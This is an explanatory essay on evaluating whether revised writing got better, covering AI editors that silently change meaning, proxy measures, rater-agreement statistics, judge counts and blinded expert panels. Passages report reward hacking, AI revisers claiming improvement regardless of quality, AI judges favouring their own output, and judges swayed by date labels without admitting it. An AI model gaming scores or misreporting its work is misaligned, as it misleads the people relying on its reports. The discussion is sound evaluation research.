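# How to tell whether revised writing got better or worse when there is no correct answer

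## What "better" and "worse" mean for a text with no correct answer

Evaluating revised writing means deciding whether a later draft is better or worse than an earlier one. This is easy for a sum, which has a right answer, or a computer program, which can be tested. A memo, an essay or a story has no correct answer, so anyone who claims that a revision improved it needs some other evidence. The problem matters more now that a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) can revise the same page fifty times in an afternoon for almost nothing.

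Suppose a manager writes a 500-word memo asking her directors to postpone an office move until spring. She estimates that moving now would cost roughly $40,000, mentions that the removal firm has often run late, and asks for a decision by Friday. She asks an AI system to improve the memo, then to improve the result, and continues until she has ten revisions. Each comes with a note describing it as clearer and more persuasive than the last. A sequence in which each draft revises the one before is a revision chain, and the manager's original is draft 0. What would show that draft 10 is better than draft 0?

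### How a text gets worse

A revision can lose or alter what the writer claimed. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, gives the example of an AI editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49 percent, the edit has made a true statement false. Kaliutau planted one such change, such as "often" to "always", in each of 80 passages. A model then reworded the text around the altered sentence, and four AI judges (language models that score or compare texts) assessed whether the meaning had survived. All four wrongly approved the altered passages more often after the rewording, by 23 to 60 percentage points. One judge approved a rewrite even though its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". If the manager's "roughly" disappeared around draft 4, a checker of this kind might therefore miss the change, especially if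 the surrounding text had also been reworded.

A revision can make a text less clear without changing any of its claims. If a memo's request for a decision by Friday moves from the first sentence to the fourth paragraph, the memo still contains it, but a director who spends thirty seconds on the page will miss it.

Even very light editing can break an argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave language models 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. One student had concluded that since the perks did not outweigh the cons, perhaps America was not ready. They asked Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to fix only the grammar. Its version said that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and still concluded that America is not ready. The edit reversed the premise, so the conclusion no longer follows, and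 it also removed the "perhaps". Every sentence in the edited version is grammatical, and a quick reader would miss the change. They chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

Revision can also make the style bland or mannered. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had three models from different companies rewrite 300 personal stories and tracked 13 features of the prose. All three changed each feature in the same direction. First-person pronouns and small grammatical words became rarer, while words grew longer and vocabulary more varied. Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third but didn't alter their direction. Some rewrites also added dramatic emphasis and literary phrasing.

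Van Nuenen measured change, which isn't always loss. Drift is cumulative change away from the original. Degradation is a loss of quality for the text's intended readers and purpose, and drift may or may not amount to it. Changing "don't" to "do not" might suit a memo to a formal board but spoil a story that someone tells about their father. Poorer fit to its readers is the remaining way a text can get worse, and nobody can detect it from the text alone.

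### Better for whom, and for what

The same fault also weighs differently from one kind of text to another. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people from fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text "slop", the popular word for low-quality AI writing. Their answers fell under the usefulness of the information, its accuracy, and the style. Three professional copy-editors then marked up news articles and short answers to search queries. In the news articles, problems of tone, coherence and relevance went with an editor's verdict of slop. In the search answers it was factual errors and bad structure. (The answers ran to about 55 words on average, which leaves little room to wander off the subject.)

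AI help can also make a text better in one respect and worse in another. Abdulhai and colleagues ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a chatbot. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than unaided writers rated theirs, but were just as satisfied with the result. The share of essays that took no side was also about 69 percent higher among heavy users. Taking no side is a failure in an opinion column, but it may be what an editor wants in a neutral briefing.

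The question "Is draft 10 better?" is therefore incomplete without a reader and a purpose. Somebody could investigate whether draft 10 is better for directors who have two minutes to read it and must decide by Friday. The answer might reverse for an auditor who reads the same memo three years later to find out what the directors knew about the cost. Social scientists who study contested concepts similarly separate what a concept means from whether an instrument measures it. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) recommends doing the same for AI, and settling the meaning first. People who skip that step tend to argue about scores when they disagree about what the memo is for.

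Having several dimensions of quality also undermines the ten notes that came with the manager's ten drafts. Imagine three drafts that rank like this:

| | Clarity | Completeness | Fit to the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Draft B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Draft C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A judge who prefers whichever draft wins on two of the three counts will prefer B to C, A to B, and C to A. A system could revise C into B, B into A, and A back into C, and that judge would call each revision an improvement even though the system ended up where it started. Small losses can also add up. If each revision drops one of the memo's twenty facts in exchange for a smoother sentence, each trade looks worthwhile, but draft 10 has only half the facts. Only a direct comparison of the last draft with the original would catch either problem.

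### Ground truth, proxies, reliability and validity

Ground truth is an answer or measurement, independent of anyone's opinion, that can show whether a judgement is right or wrong. The removal firm's written quote is ground truth for the cost of the move, but nothing similar exists for "more persuasive". Researchers often use human ratings instead, but Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) warn in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that these are an unreliable substitute. They looked at how different papers used one well-known collection of rated summaries to test AI judges on "fluency". The papers defined the word differently or not at all, and one used a scale from 1 to 3 while another used a scale that went up to 100.

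A human rating is better thought of as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for quality. This idea is about as old as computer grading. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), Page used "trin" for an intrinsic quality that a reader cares about, such as apt word choice, and "prox" for something a computer could count in its place, such as the proportion of uncommon words. His program combined 30 proxes, including the number of commas and the average word length, in a formula fitted to teachers' grades. On 138 new essays, the program's grades matched those of individual teachers about as well as the teachers' grades matched one another, even though it largely ignored word order.

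Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgements of the same text agree. Page had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers judging each essay independently. The reliability of the eight pooled ratings was 0.85 for mechanics and 0.72 for creativity, where 1 means perfect consistency.

Validity is how well a measure captures the quality its users want to measure. A spelling test might be a valid measure of spelling, but it would be a poor measure of whether the manager's argument holds up. Chehbouni and colleagues describe random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error, which repeating the measurement does not remove, as a problem of validity.

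Word count shows how far apart the two can be. Its reliability is perfect: count the memo a thousand times and the answer is 500 a thousand times. It even looks rather good as a proxy. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, took 1,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10 and found a correlation of 0.73 between length and the scores that human raters gave. They then used 100 scored essays to translate length into grades. On the remaining essays, length alone reached 0.688 on a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The best of 18 freely downloadable AI models, working from the scoring guide without that calibration, managed 0.604. (One proprietary model did reach 0.748, though on only 50 essays.)

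In *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, Jeon and Strube (2021) call length "a factor irrelevant to writing proficiency". That is probably too strong, since a thirteen-year-old with more to say will usually write more. But the correlation is across different pupils, so it gives no reason to think that adding words to a given essay improves it. Judged by word count, the manager's eleven drafts would tie if they all stayed at 500 words. If draft 10 grew to 800 words, it would rank first, even though her directors might not finish reading it.

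Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn the distinction into a two-part test. *S* is the probability that a judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the relevant quality alone, and *R* is the probability that it changes after a small edit that alters that quality. A judge that always returns the same verdict has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, and the researchers compare it to a thermometer welded to a single reading. They also prove that neither number limits the other, so evidence that a judge is steady can't show that it notices anything. Word count, for example, stays the same whenever one word is swapped for another, even "roughly" for "exactly". Seven AI judges did better than that when asked whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence, but they still missed about two thirds of the edits that mattered, with an *R* of 0.319 at an *S*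 of 0.945.

An imperfect proxy can be harmless until someone starts optimizing it. Any score reflects quality plus other factors. When a teacher uses the score to compare two ordinary essays, the other factors are mostly noise. When a system generates hundreds of versions and keeps the highest scorer, it selects for both quality and the other factors. Quality is hard to raise and the other factors are often easy to change, so later gains come more and more from the other factors. In Page's data, average word length correlated at 0.51 with the teachers' grades, and a pupil who learned this could replace every "use" with "utilize" to raise the score. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In AI the usual term is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy's score while the quality it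 stands for stays the same or falls. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because it only takes a procedure that keeps whatever scores well.

### Why the reviser's word counts for little

The manager already has ten opinions on her drafts, all from the system that wrote them. But the system's note would probably have read the same whether or not the draft had improved. Suppose the system reports an improvement 95 times in 100 when the draft got better, and 90 times in 100 when it didn't. Someone who thought the chance of improvement was 50 percent should raise it to only about 51 percent after reading the note. The opinion isn't independent either, because whatever led the system to drop "roughly" is likely to make the loss look unimportant on review. AI judges may also favour answers they generated themselves, a bias that *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) calls self-enhancement.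 Human authors aren't obviously more reliable, given how satisfied the heavy chatbot users were with essays that they found less their own.

An outside judge who knows which draft is newer has a related problem, because people tend to take "revised" to mean "improved". *The revision bias* (Garcia-Rada, John and colleagues, 2019) studied this with consumer products. In one experiment, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes it, most people preferred a long selfie stick to a short one, but twice as many chose the short one when it was labeled "newer". *The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives* traces a further disadvantage of older options to how people learn from experience. People avoid going back to something that disappointed them, so they never correct an unlucky first impression. For example, a director who read draft 2 on a bad morning and disliked it won't reread it.

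Such labels affect AI judges too. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of creative texts, with one labelled as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the labels. The swap shifted choices towards the text with the later date by 9 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model. Four models' explanations never mentioned the date, and the other two models' seldom did. The labels were years rather than draft numbers, and the models, including GPT-4o, are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current judges reading memos. Still, asking a judge whether the label influenced it looks like a poor safeguard when hiding the label is so easy.

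A judgement is blind when the judge doesn't know which draft is newer, or who or what wrote it. To arrange this, someone removes the dates, file names and tracked changes and shuffles the drafts. This won't always work, since readers who know AI prose well can often recognise it from the style.

The evidence must come from a source other than the reviser. Experts can score each draft against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, or readers can pick the better of two drafts, which is called a pairwise comparison. Agreement statistics then indicate how much these verdicts depend on who the judges are. Researchers can also test what readers understood, check a draft claim by claim against draft 0, or have an AI judge the drafts.

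## How far judges agree, and how many are needed

One director's opinion of draft 10 matters more if the other directors would probably share it. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade the same 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers set no common standard because they wanted to see how educated people's opinions of writing differ when grading is uncontrolled.

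When 53 readers graded papers on a nine-grade scale, 94 percent of the papers received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five. These figures make the disagreement look worse than it was, because the range of grades tends to widen with every extra reader. If grades typically differed from a paper's average by a grade and a half, 53 readers would usually give it about seven of the nine grades. The correlation between two readers is a better guide. It is 1 when their grades rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, and the median here was 0.31. If grades roughly follow a bell curve, two readers with that correlation would put two randomly chosen papers in the same order about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

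More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or from the tastes of individual readers. The rest included substantial agreement on general merit, plus five "schools of thought". The researchers found these by factor analysis, used here to find groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and "flavor" (roughly, the writer's personality on the page). Profession explained less than one might expect, as readers in each field, including law, agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with others in their own field.

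### Four measures of agreement

Correlation suits grades but is awkward for verdicts such as "the newer draft is better". It also misses differences in harshness, since two readers' grades can correlate perfectly even if one reader always grades two points lower. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) reviews the alternatives for radiologists, who rate image quality and often have no reference standard either. Four measures are enough for most studies of revised writing.

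| Measure | Formula | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | *A* = matching verdicts ÷ all verdicts | Verdicts in categories, as a first look |
| Cohen's kappa | κ = (*A* − *C*) ÷ (1 − *C*) | Two judges who both sort every text or pair into categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | α = 1 − (*D* ÷ *X*) | Two or more judges, any kind of scale, even with ratings missing |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | ICC = *T* ÷ (*T* + *J* + *E*) | Scores on a scale, usually from several judges |

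Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it can overstate how well judges agree, because two judges who answer "new" to everything agree every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each category. This chance agreement comes from multiplying the two judges' shares for each category and adding up the products. Kappa is the judges' improvement over chance agreement divided by the largest improvement possible. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and below 0 for less than chance.

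Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. It equals 1 − *D*/*X*, where *D* is the average disagreement between ratings of the same text and *X* is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. For categories, a mismatch counts as 1. For scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 2 against a 9 counts as 49. Alpha is the natural choice if ten directors can each rate only some of the drafts.

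The intraclass correlation divides the variation in a set of scores into differences between texts (*T*), differences in how harsh the judges are (*J*), and everything else (*E*). It has several versions, and Geijer and colleagues recommend choosing between them by asking four questions. Will the same judges score every text? Are they a sample from a larger population, or the only judges of interest? Does the reliability of a single judge matter, or that of an average across judges? Must judges give the same scores, or only the same pattern of scores?

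That last choice can change the answer completely. Suppose one judge gives three drafts 5, 6 and 7, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. If only the pattern matters, the ICC is 1. If the scores must match, it is 0.33. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, in which three evaluators scored 132 chatbot answers to dental patients, gives the formula for matching scores:

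ICC = (*B* − *E*) ÷ (*B* + (*R* − 1)*E* + *R*(*H* − *E*) ÷ *n*)

Here *R* is the number of judges and *n* is the number of texts. *B*, *H* and *E* are the mean squares (a standard measure of variation) for texts, judges and the remainder. For the three drafts, *B* is 2, *H* is 6 and *E* is 0, so the result is 2 ÷ 6. A harsh judge doesn't distort the comparison between drafts if the same two people rate every draft. But if the lenient judge rates draft 0 and the harsh one rates draft 10, the revision will look two points worse than it is.

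### How kappa can fall when agreement rises

Suppose two judges compare 100 pairs of drafts blind. In 45 pairs both prefer the newer draft, in 25 both prefer the older one, and the 30 disagreements split evenly. Agreement is 0.70. Each judge prefers the newer draft 60 times and the older one 40 times, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.375.

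Now suppose both judges prefer the newer draft in 80 pairs, they never both prefer the older one, and the 20 disagreements again split evenly. Agreement rises to 0.80. But each judge now chooses the newer draft 90 times in 100, so chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and kappa is −0.02 ÷ 0.18, or about −0.11.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. When nearly all the verdicts fall into one category, two judges will agree on most pairs even if they choose their exceptions at random, so the only test is whether they choose the same exceptions. Here each judge preferred the older draft in ten pairs, but they never both preferred it in the same pair. Random choices would have overlapped about once. Krippendorff's alpha is also −0.11, so switching to it wouldn't help.

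There are two possible explanations for the 80 pairs. The revisions may be better almost every time, leaving the judges few exceptions to find. Or both judges may favour something newer drafts tend to have, such as length, whether or not the drafts are better. Neither the 0.80 nor the −0.11 is enough to tell which explanation is right. The manager could learn more by adding pairs in which the newer draft is plainly worse, for example because someone deliberately damaged it.

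Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, ran into the paradox with real data. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomized individuals or whole communities. Almost all the trials had randomized individuals, and one evaluator put every trial in that category. Observed agreement was 0.842 and kappa was 0.042. They recommend always using another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which came out at 0.881. (AC1 can't normally exceed observed agreement. The 0.842 appears to be the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed, and counting pair by pair gives about 0.895.)

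AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, *C* is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of all verdicts in one of them. For the lopsided 100 pairs, *C* is 0.18 instead of 0.82, and AC1 is 0.76. But two judges who answered "new" at random nine times in ten, without reading anything, would be expected to score 0.78. So "always" seems too strong, at least for judging revisions. Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more measures. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking each category separately, since an overall figure can hide the problem. With only two judges and two verdicts, the simplest remedy is to publish all four counts.

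Agreement can also be low whichever statistic is used. Shaib and colleagues asked three copy-editors whether whole texts were "slop", and the editors' pairwise kappas were −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01. AC1 for the same pairs was only 0.07, 0.21 and 0.16. The editors agreed much more about which passages were at fault. In the news articles, between 64 and 80 percent of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with another's, depending on the pair. Asking about particular faults may also help, but the evidence depends on the statistic. AC1 ranged from 0.15 for structure to 0.75 for factual errors, while kappa stayed below 0.2 for every fault.

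### How many judges

If single judges are this unreliable, the obvious remedy is to average several. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, predicts the reliability of an average of *n* judges from the reliability *r* of one:

reliability of the average = *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Part of each score reflects what the judges have in common, and the rest is particular to one judge. Averaging the scores of *n* judges keeps the shared part and divides the variance of the rest by *n*. If the correlation between judges is 0.31, as among Diederich's readers, the average of five judges' scores has a reliability of about 0.69. Nine judges bring it to about 0.80, which many researchers treat as good enough. Each further judge adds less than the one before, so reaching 0.90 takes about 20.

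With two judges, reliability is only 0.47. The College Board's English Composition Test of December 1963 based each score on two readings, and 145 readers marked essays by about 80,000 candidates within a week, according to *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964). These readers were presumably more reliable than Diederich's would have been, because an examination normally gives its readers a shared standard.

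The formula can also estimate a single judge's reliability from the reliability of a pooled group. Page's figures for eight pooled teachers, 0.85 for mechanics and 0.72 for creativity, imply about 0.41 and 0.24 for a single teacher. A published reliability therefore means little unless you know how many judges were pooled. *Better Together*, which tested a rubric for scoring written intelligence reports, gives the ICC both for a single rater and for the average of several raters, and explains that the right one depends on how people will use the rubric.

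The number of judges needed also depends on what they are judging. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters scored chatbots' answers to patients. For clarity, the ICC was 0.211 for a single rater and 0.445 for the mean of three. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same increase, but this doesn't confirm the formula, because both ICCs were calculated from the same ratings by equivalent algebra. A reliability of 0.80 would take four raters for overall quality, 15 for clarity and 22 for relevance. These numbers are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for a single rater on clarity ran from 0.08 to 0.35, so clarity could require anywhere from 8 to 46 raters.

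Reliable judgments are harder to get for a chain of revisions, because drafts of one memo resemble each other much more than 300 essays by different students do. Reliability depends on how much the texts differ as well as on how careful the judges are. Among Diederich's readers, 31 parts of the variation were common and 69 were everything else. If the drafts differ half as much as the essays did and the rest stays the same, the common variance falls to a quarter, or 7.75 parts. The reliability of one judge then drops to about 0.10, and reaching 0.80 takes about 36 judges instead of nine. Asking judges to compare two drafts directly may reduce the noise, but a preference test needs its own sample size calculation.

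If only twelve directors will read the memo and the manager asks all twelve, she doesn't have to generalize to other directors. But some of them might give a different answer tomorrow.

### What extra judges cannot fix

The Spearman-Brown formula treats everything the judges share as the thing they are supposed to measure, so averaging does not remove a bias they have in common. Suppose half of the common variance in Diederich's data reflected the quality of the papers, and the other half reflected a liking for long words that had nothing to do with quality. The correlation between two readers would still be 0.31, and the reliability of nine readers' average would still be 0.80, but that average would have a correlation of only 0.63 with actual quality. With 900 readers, reliability would rise above 0.99, while the correlation with quality would level off at 0.71.

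Judges can therefore agree closely and still be wrong. Nine directors might all prefer draft 10 because it reads smoothly, and all miss that "roughly" is gone from the cost estimate. Using judges with different backgrounds helps if their biases differ, but using nine copies of one AI model helps very little because they probably share most of their biases.

Low agreement limits validity when all the judges are trying to measure the same quality. In standard test theory, a score's correlation with that quality can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For one reader with a reliability of 0.31, the maximum is about 0.56. This argument doesn't apply when a finance director and a facilities director want different things from a memo, because each can judge it well for their own purposes and still disagree with the other.

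### Noise or information

Researchers disagree about whether a study should average such differences away as noise or report them as real differences between readers. Diederich and colleagues described their study as a step toward closer agreement, but also said they wanted to reveal differences of opinion, not to achieve unanimity. Later critics, including Haswell, called the study reductive, and one charged that its aim was "to simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing. Haswell has since defended Diederich, arguing that the scoring scale Diederich built on the five factors was meant to give teachers a common vocabulary for resolving their differences, and that other people turned it into a device for passing and failing students.

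Researchers who study AI training data now make the same argument, and they usually call real disagreement "human label variation". *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025; the German word means "an end in itself") argues for preserving it. The paper cites an analysis of two collections of human preferences between AI answers, in which people disagreed about more than 30 percent of the examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. Yet major public collections of such preferences rely on a single person for each example or merge several verdicts into one, so a model trained on them gets no sign that people disagreed.

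It would also be a mistake to keep every disagreement, because some judges are careless or misread the instructions. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) observes that most work treats variation as either all noise or all real, and that the two are hard to separate. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models a reader's label as depending on the view of the text that readers share, the reader's own departure from that view, how difficult or ambiguous the text is for everyone, the reader's stable habits, and passing noise. For example, a director who marks draft 10 down because she wants the cost first is departing from the shared view. A director who marks every draft down is showing a stable habit, and if another read the draft on his phone in a taxi, his label includes passing noise.

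One round of ratings can't separate readers' stable personal differences from passing noise, but asking the same people again after a few weeks helps. Suppose that different readers' grades correlate at 0.31, while each reader's two sets of grades correlate at 0.60. Then about 31 percent of the variance is shared, 29 percent is stable and personal, and 40 percent is passing noise. Averaging over more readers or more repetitions reduces the noise. The personal differences remain when the same readers repeat the exercise. Adding readers makes those differences affect the average less, but the readers still disagree.

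Even a reader who changes her mind may not have made a mistake. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), readers divided a text into segments and labeled the function of each. On a second reading, a human reader tended to keep the boundaries but change the labels, including where more than one interpretation was legitimate. Similarly, Shaib's copy-editors agreed with each other more on which passages were faulty than on whether the whole text was slop. So the 40 percent in the example above is probably an upper limit on carelessness.

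Some disagreement can also come from how the question is asked. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which the criteria can be read in more than one way, so that one person may find several ratings reasonable. Most studies still make people choose a single rating. Suppose 60 of 100 readers choose draft 10 and 40 choose draft 9. If each reader found only one draft acceptable, draft 10 is acceptable to 60 of them. But if the 40 thought both drafts were fine and picked one because they had to, draft 10 is acceptable to all 100, and the votes are the same. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the full set of acceptable answers from forced choices alone, unless people are told what to do when more than one answer seems right.

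*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* offers a simple first remedy, which is to add a clearly defined "tie" option. Where that isn't possible, it suggests asking readers to mark every rating they consider reasonable, called a response set. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, selecting an AI judge by its agreement with forced-choice human ratings led to choices up to 31 percent worse than selecting by response sets. The experiments used existing human ratings that contained no response sets, so the researchers simulated them under a range of assumptions. The 31 percent therefore indicates how bad the problem could get, and the typical loss may be smaller. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on the simulation, and adding a tie option takes almost no effort.

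Averaging makes the most sense when the question has a definite answer, such as whether draft 10 still asks for a decision by Friday, or when the same readers give different answers a week later. A split is most worth reporting when it persists and readers can explain it. Groups of readers that appear in a single analysis call for more caution. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) found broad agreement among 20 readers of 38 essays, along with three weak "schools of thought", but warned that the schools might be chance groupings. A group is more believable if the same readers agree with each other again on new texts.

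The manager can get opposite results from averaging the scores and from counting how many directors prefer each draft. Suppose six directors score draft 10 one point above draft 0, and four score it two points below. The average falls by 0.2 points, although most of the directors prefer draft 10. If the four all explain that they can no longer find the cost estimate, she learns of a problem that neither the average nor the majority shows, and she can put the estimate back.

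## Expert panels that score drafts against criteria

The manager's directors gave her only overall scores, so she had to question four of them to learn what was wrong with draft 10. An expert panel should provide that information from the start. Several people who know the kind of writing score each draft on a rubric, so a draft that has become clearer but lost its cost estimate scores higher on one criterion and lower on another.

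### How to run a panel

Somebody has to write the rubric before any judge sees a draft, because otherwise it is too easy to pick criteria that suit the draft one already likes. An item such as "clarity, 1 to 5" leaves each judge to decide what a 3 means. A better item for the memo would be "Could a director who reads only the first three sentences say what she has to decide, and by when?", with 5 points for both, 3 for one and 1 for neither. It also helps to ask judges for an overall score and keep it out of the total, since a draft might improve on every listed item and still be worse.

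The judges then practise on texts that aren't part of the test. Shaib and colleagues first had five copy-editors mark up the same ten news articles and ten short answers on their own, then brought them together to compare notes. Most of the disagreements were about the instructions. They hadn't settled whether to mark every fault or only the worst ones, or whether "fluency" meant natural-sounding language or correct grammar. Practice can clear up confusion like this, but full agreement shouldn't be the goal, because judges who have talked each other into one view will look reliable even if that view is wrong.

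Next, the organizer blinds the drafts and puts them all in the same typeface. Authors' identities can be hard to hide. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), each of 127 manuscripts went to two reviewers, one of whom received a copy without the authors' names and institutions. The blinding worked for only 73 percent of those reviewers. The blinded reviewers wrote slightly better reviews, averaging 3.5 against 3.1 on a five-point scale. But Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues looked at six such trials in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) and found no effect on the quality of reviews or the rate of rejection. Hiding the author may therefore matter less than hiding which draft is newer, because people strongly associate "revised" with "improved".

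Judges should read in random order, because people often become harsher or more lenient as they go. No judge should read two drafts from the same chain, because someone who has read draft 0 will recognize draft 10 and find it easier to follow. Suppose a company has 20 memos, each in its original form and as a tenth draft, and wants to know whether an AI system improves memos in general. One judge reads ten originals and the tenth drafts of the other ten memos, and a second judge reads the remaining 20 texts. A harsh judge then lowers the average for originals and revisions equally. More pairs of judges can repeat this with a new random split.

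Panel scores are much less informative when there is only one memo. Suppose six directors score draft 0 on a five-point scale, six others score draft 10, and scores for the same draft have a standard deviation of one point. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of about 0.58 points. Draft 10 would have to score well over a point higher before the manager could rule out luck in who read which draft.

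Keeping the drafts apart also has a drawback. A judge who reads only draft 10 can't notice that "roughly" has disappeared. The rubric can partly make up for this with questions such as "How sure is the writer of the cost?", since the organizer can compare the answers across drafts.

After scoring, the judges guess which version they read, with "don't know" as an option. If a share *k* of them can tell and the rest guess at random, the proportion of correct guesses is *h* = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2, so *k* = 2*h* − 1. If 60 percent guess correctly, about 20 percent could tell. This figure can mislead when the revision is a real improvement, because judges may guess "revised" just because the draft is good. Asking them what gave the version away therefore helps. An answer like "there was still a date in the footer" points to a failure of blinding, while "it was well organized" might not.

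### Journals' tests of peer review

Medical journals have come closest to testing whether revision improves a text. In *Manuscript Quality Before and After Peer Review and Editing at Annals of Internal Medicine*, Goodman, Berlin and colleagues (1994) studied 111 research papers that the journal had accepted. Forty-four experts scored the papers on 34 items, each from 1 to 5. Different experts scored the submitted and final versions, and none of them knew what the study was about. The average item score rose by 0.23 points from 3.5, and 33 of the 34 items improved. Bruce and colleagues describe the scale as measuring whether authors explain their research fully and clearly enough for a reader to judge it. It doesn't measure the quality of the research, so an honest and complete account of a badly designed study can score well.

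The blinding in this study was good, but the sample left out papers that the journal rejected, some of which may have become worse during review. The study also had no comparison group that revised without reviewers. Authors who set a paper aside for three months and then reread it might have improved it too.

In *Readers' evaluation of effect of peer review and editing*, Pierie, Walvoort and Overbeke (1996) recruited 100 readers of a Dutch medical journal, with equal numbers of medical students, recent graduates, general practitioners and specialists. Each reader received two articles in three versions that looked alike: as submitted, as accepted after peer review, and as published after editing. One reader from each group judged each of the 50 articles. Peer review significantly improved scores on 14 of 23 questions about quality, and editing did so on 11 of 16, especially in style and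 readability. The four groups generally gave similar scores. An older survey of 55 readers by Hofmans (1986) found that heavy rewriting at another Dutch journal made its articles shorter and more readable.

But Pierie's readers had all the versions in front of them, and 72 percent correctly identified which was which. If they were choosing between two versions, about 44 percent could tell and the rest were guessing. Suppose readers add half a point to whichever version they believe is newer. The newer version then gains 0.22 points without being any better (0.72 × 0.5 − 0.28 × 0.5), about as much as Goodman's papers improved. Pierie and colleagues thought biases would have had a negligible effect. The probability value for the overall score after peer review was 0.00001, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a shared preference for newer versions would produce small probability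 values too.

The best of these studies is *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007), a randomized trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. Each paper went to the usual two clinical reviewers, either alone or with a statistical reviewer, a suggestion to use a reporting checklist, or both. The main analysis covered 115 papers, including 16 that the journal rejected after review. Two of the researchers scored the first and last versions of each paper on an extended form of Goodman's scale, which has 36 items and a possible total of 36 to 180. The first versions averaged 84.5.

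Papers in the two groups without a statistical reviewer gained 4.5 and 4.7 points. In the two groups with one, they gained 9.1 and 11.3. The researchers put the effect of adding a statistical reviewer at 5.5 points and that of the checklist at 0.9, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. (Their 95 percent confidence interval for the 5.5 points, 4.3 to 6.7, looks too narrow. The sample size and the spread of the changes imply an interval of roughly 3 to 8, which still excludes zero.)

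Both evaluators knew which version was the first and which the last, so the gain of about 4.5 points under ordinary review could partly reflect an expectation that papers improve. The 5.5-point difference between groups is much safer, because an expectation that applies equally to every final version cancels out. It could be distorted only if the evaluators knew which papers had gone to a statistician. To check this, the evaluators tried to guess which ones had. They answered "don't know" for 20 papers and were right about 60.8 percent of the other 79. The confidence interval of 49 to 72 percent includes what chance would produce.

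Even if the evaluators could sometimes tell which papers a statistician had reviewed, their bias would have had to be very large to explain the effect. If they were wrong equally often about both groups, they would have believed this of about 61 percent of the papers that had a statistical reviewer and 39 percent of those that hadn't. To produce a 5.5-point difference through bias alone, they would have had to add about 25 points to each paper they believed had one, more than the standard deviation between papers, which was 19. They were slightly better at guessing which papers had involved a checklist (65.3 percent correct), though the checklist had no clear effect on quality. Perhaps checklists led to changes that were easy to recognize but didn't matter much.

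Cobo and colleagues note that the benefit may have come from having a third reviewer of any kind, since the trial had no group with an extra clinician. The 5.5-point benefit can be expressed as 3.8 percent of the scale's range, 0.86 standard deviations of the changes between versions, or 0.29 standard deviations of the differences between papers. The last figure is probably the most meaningful to a reader, and implies that a middling paper would move from the 50th percentile to about the 61st.

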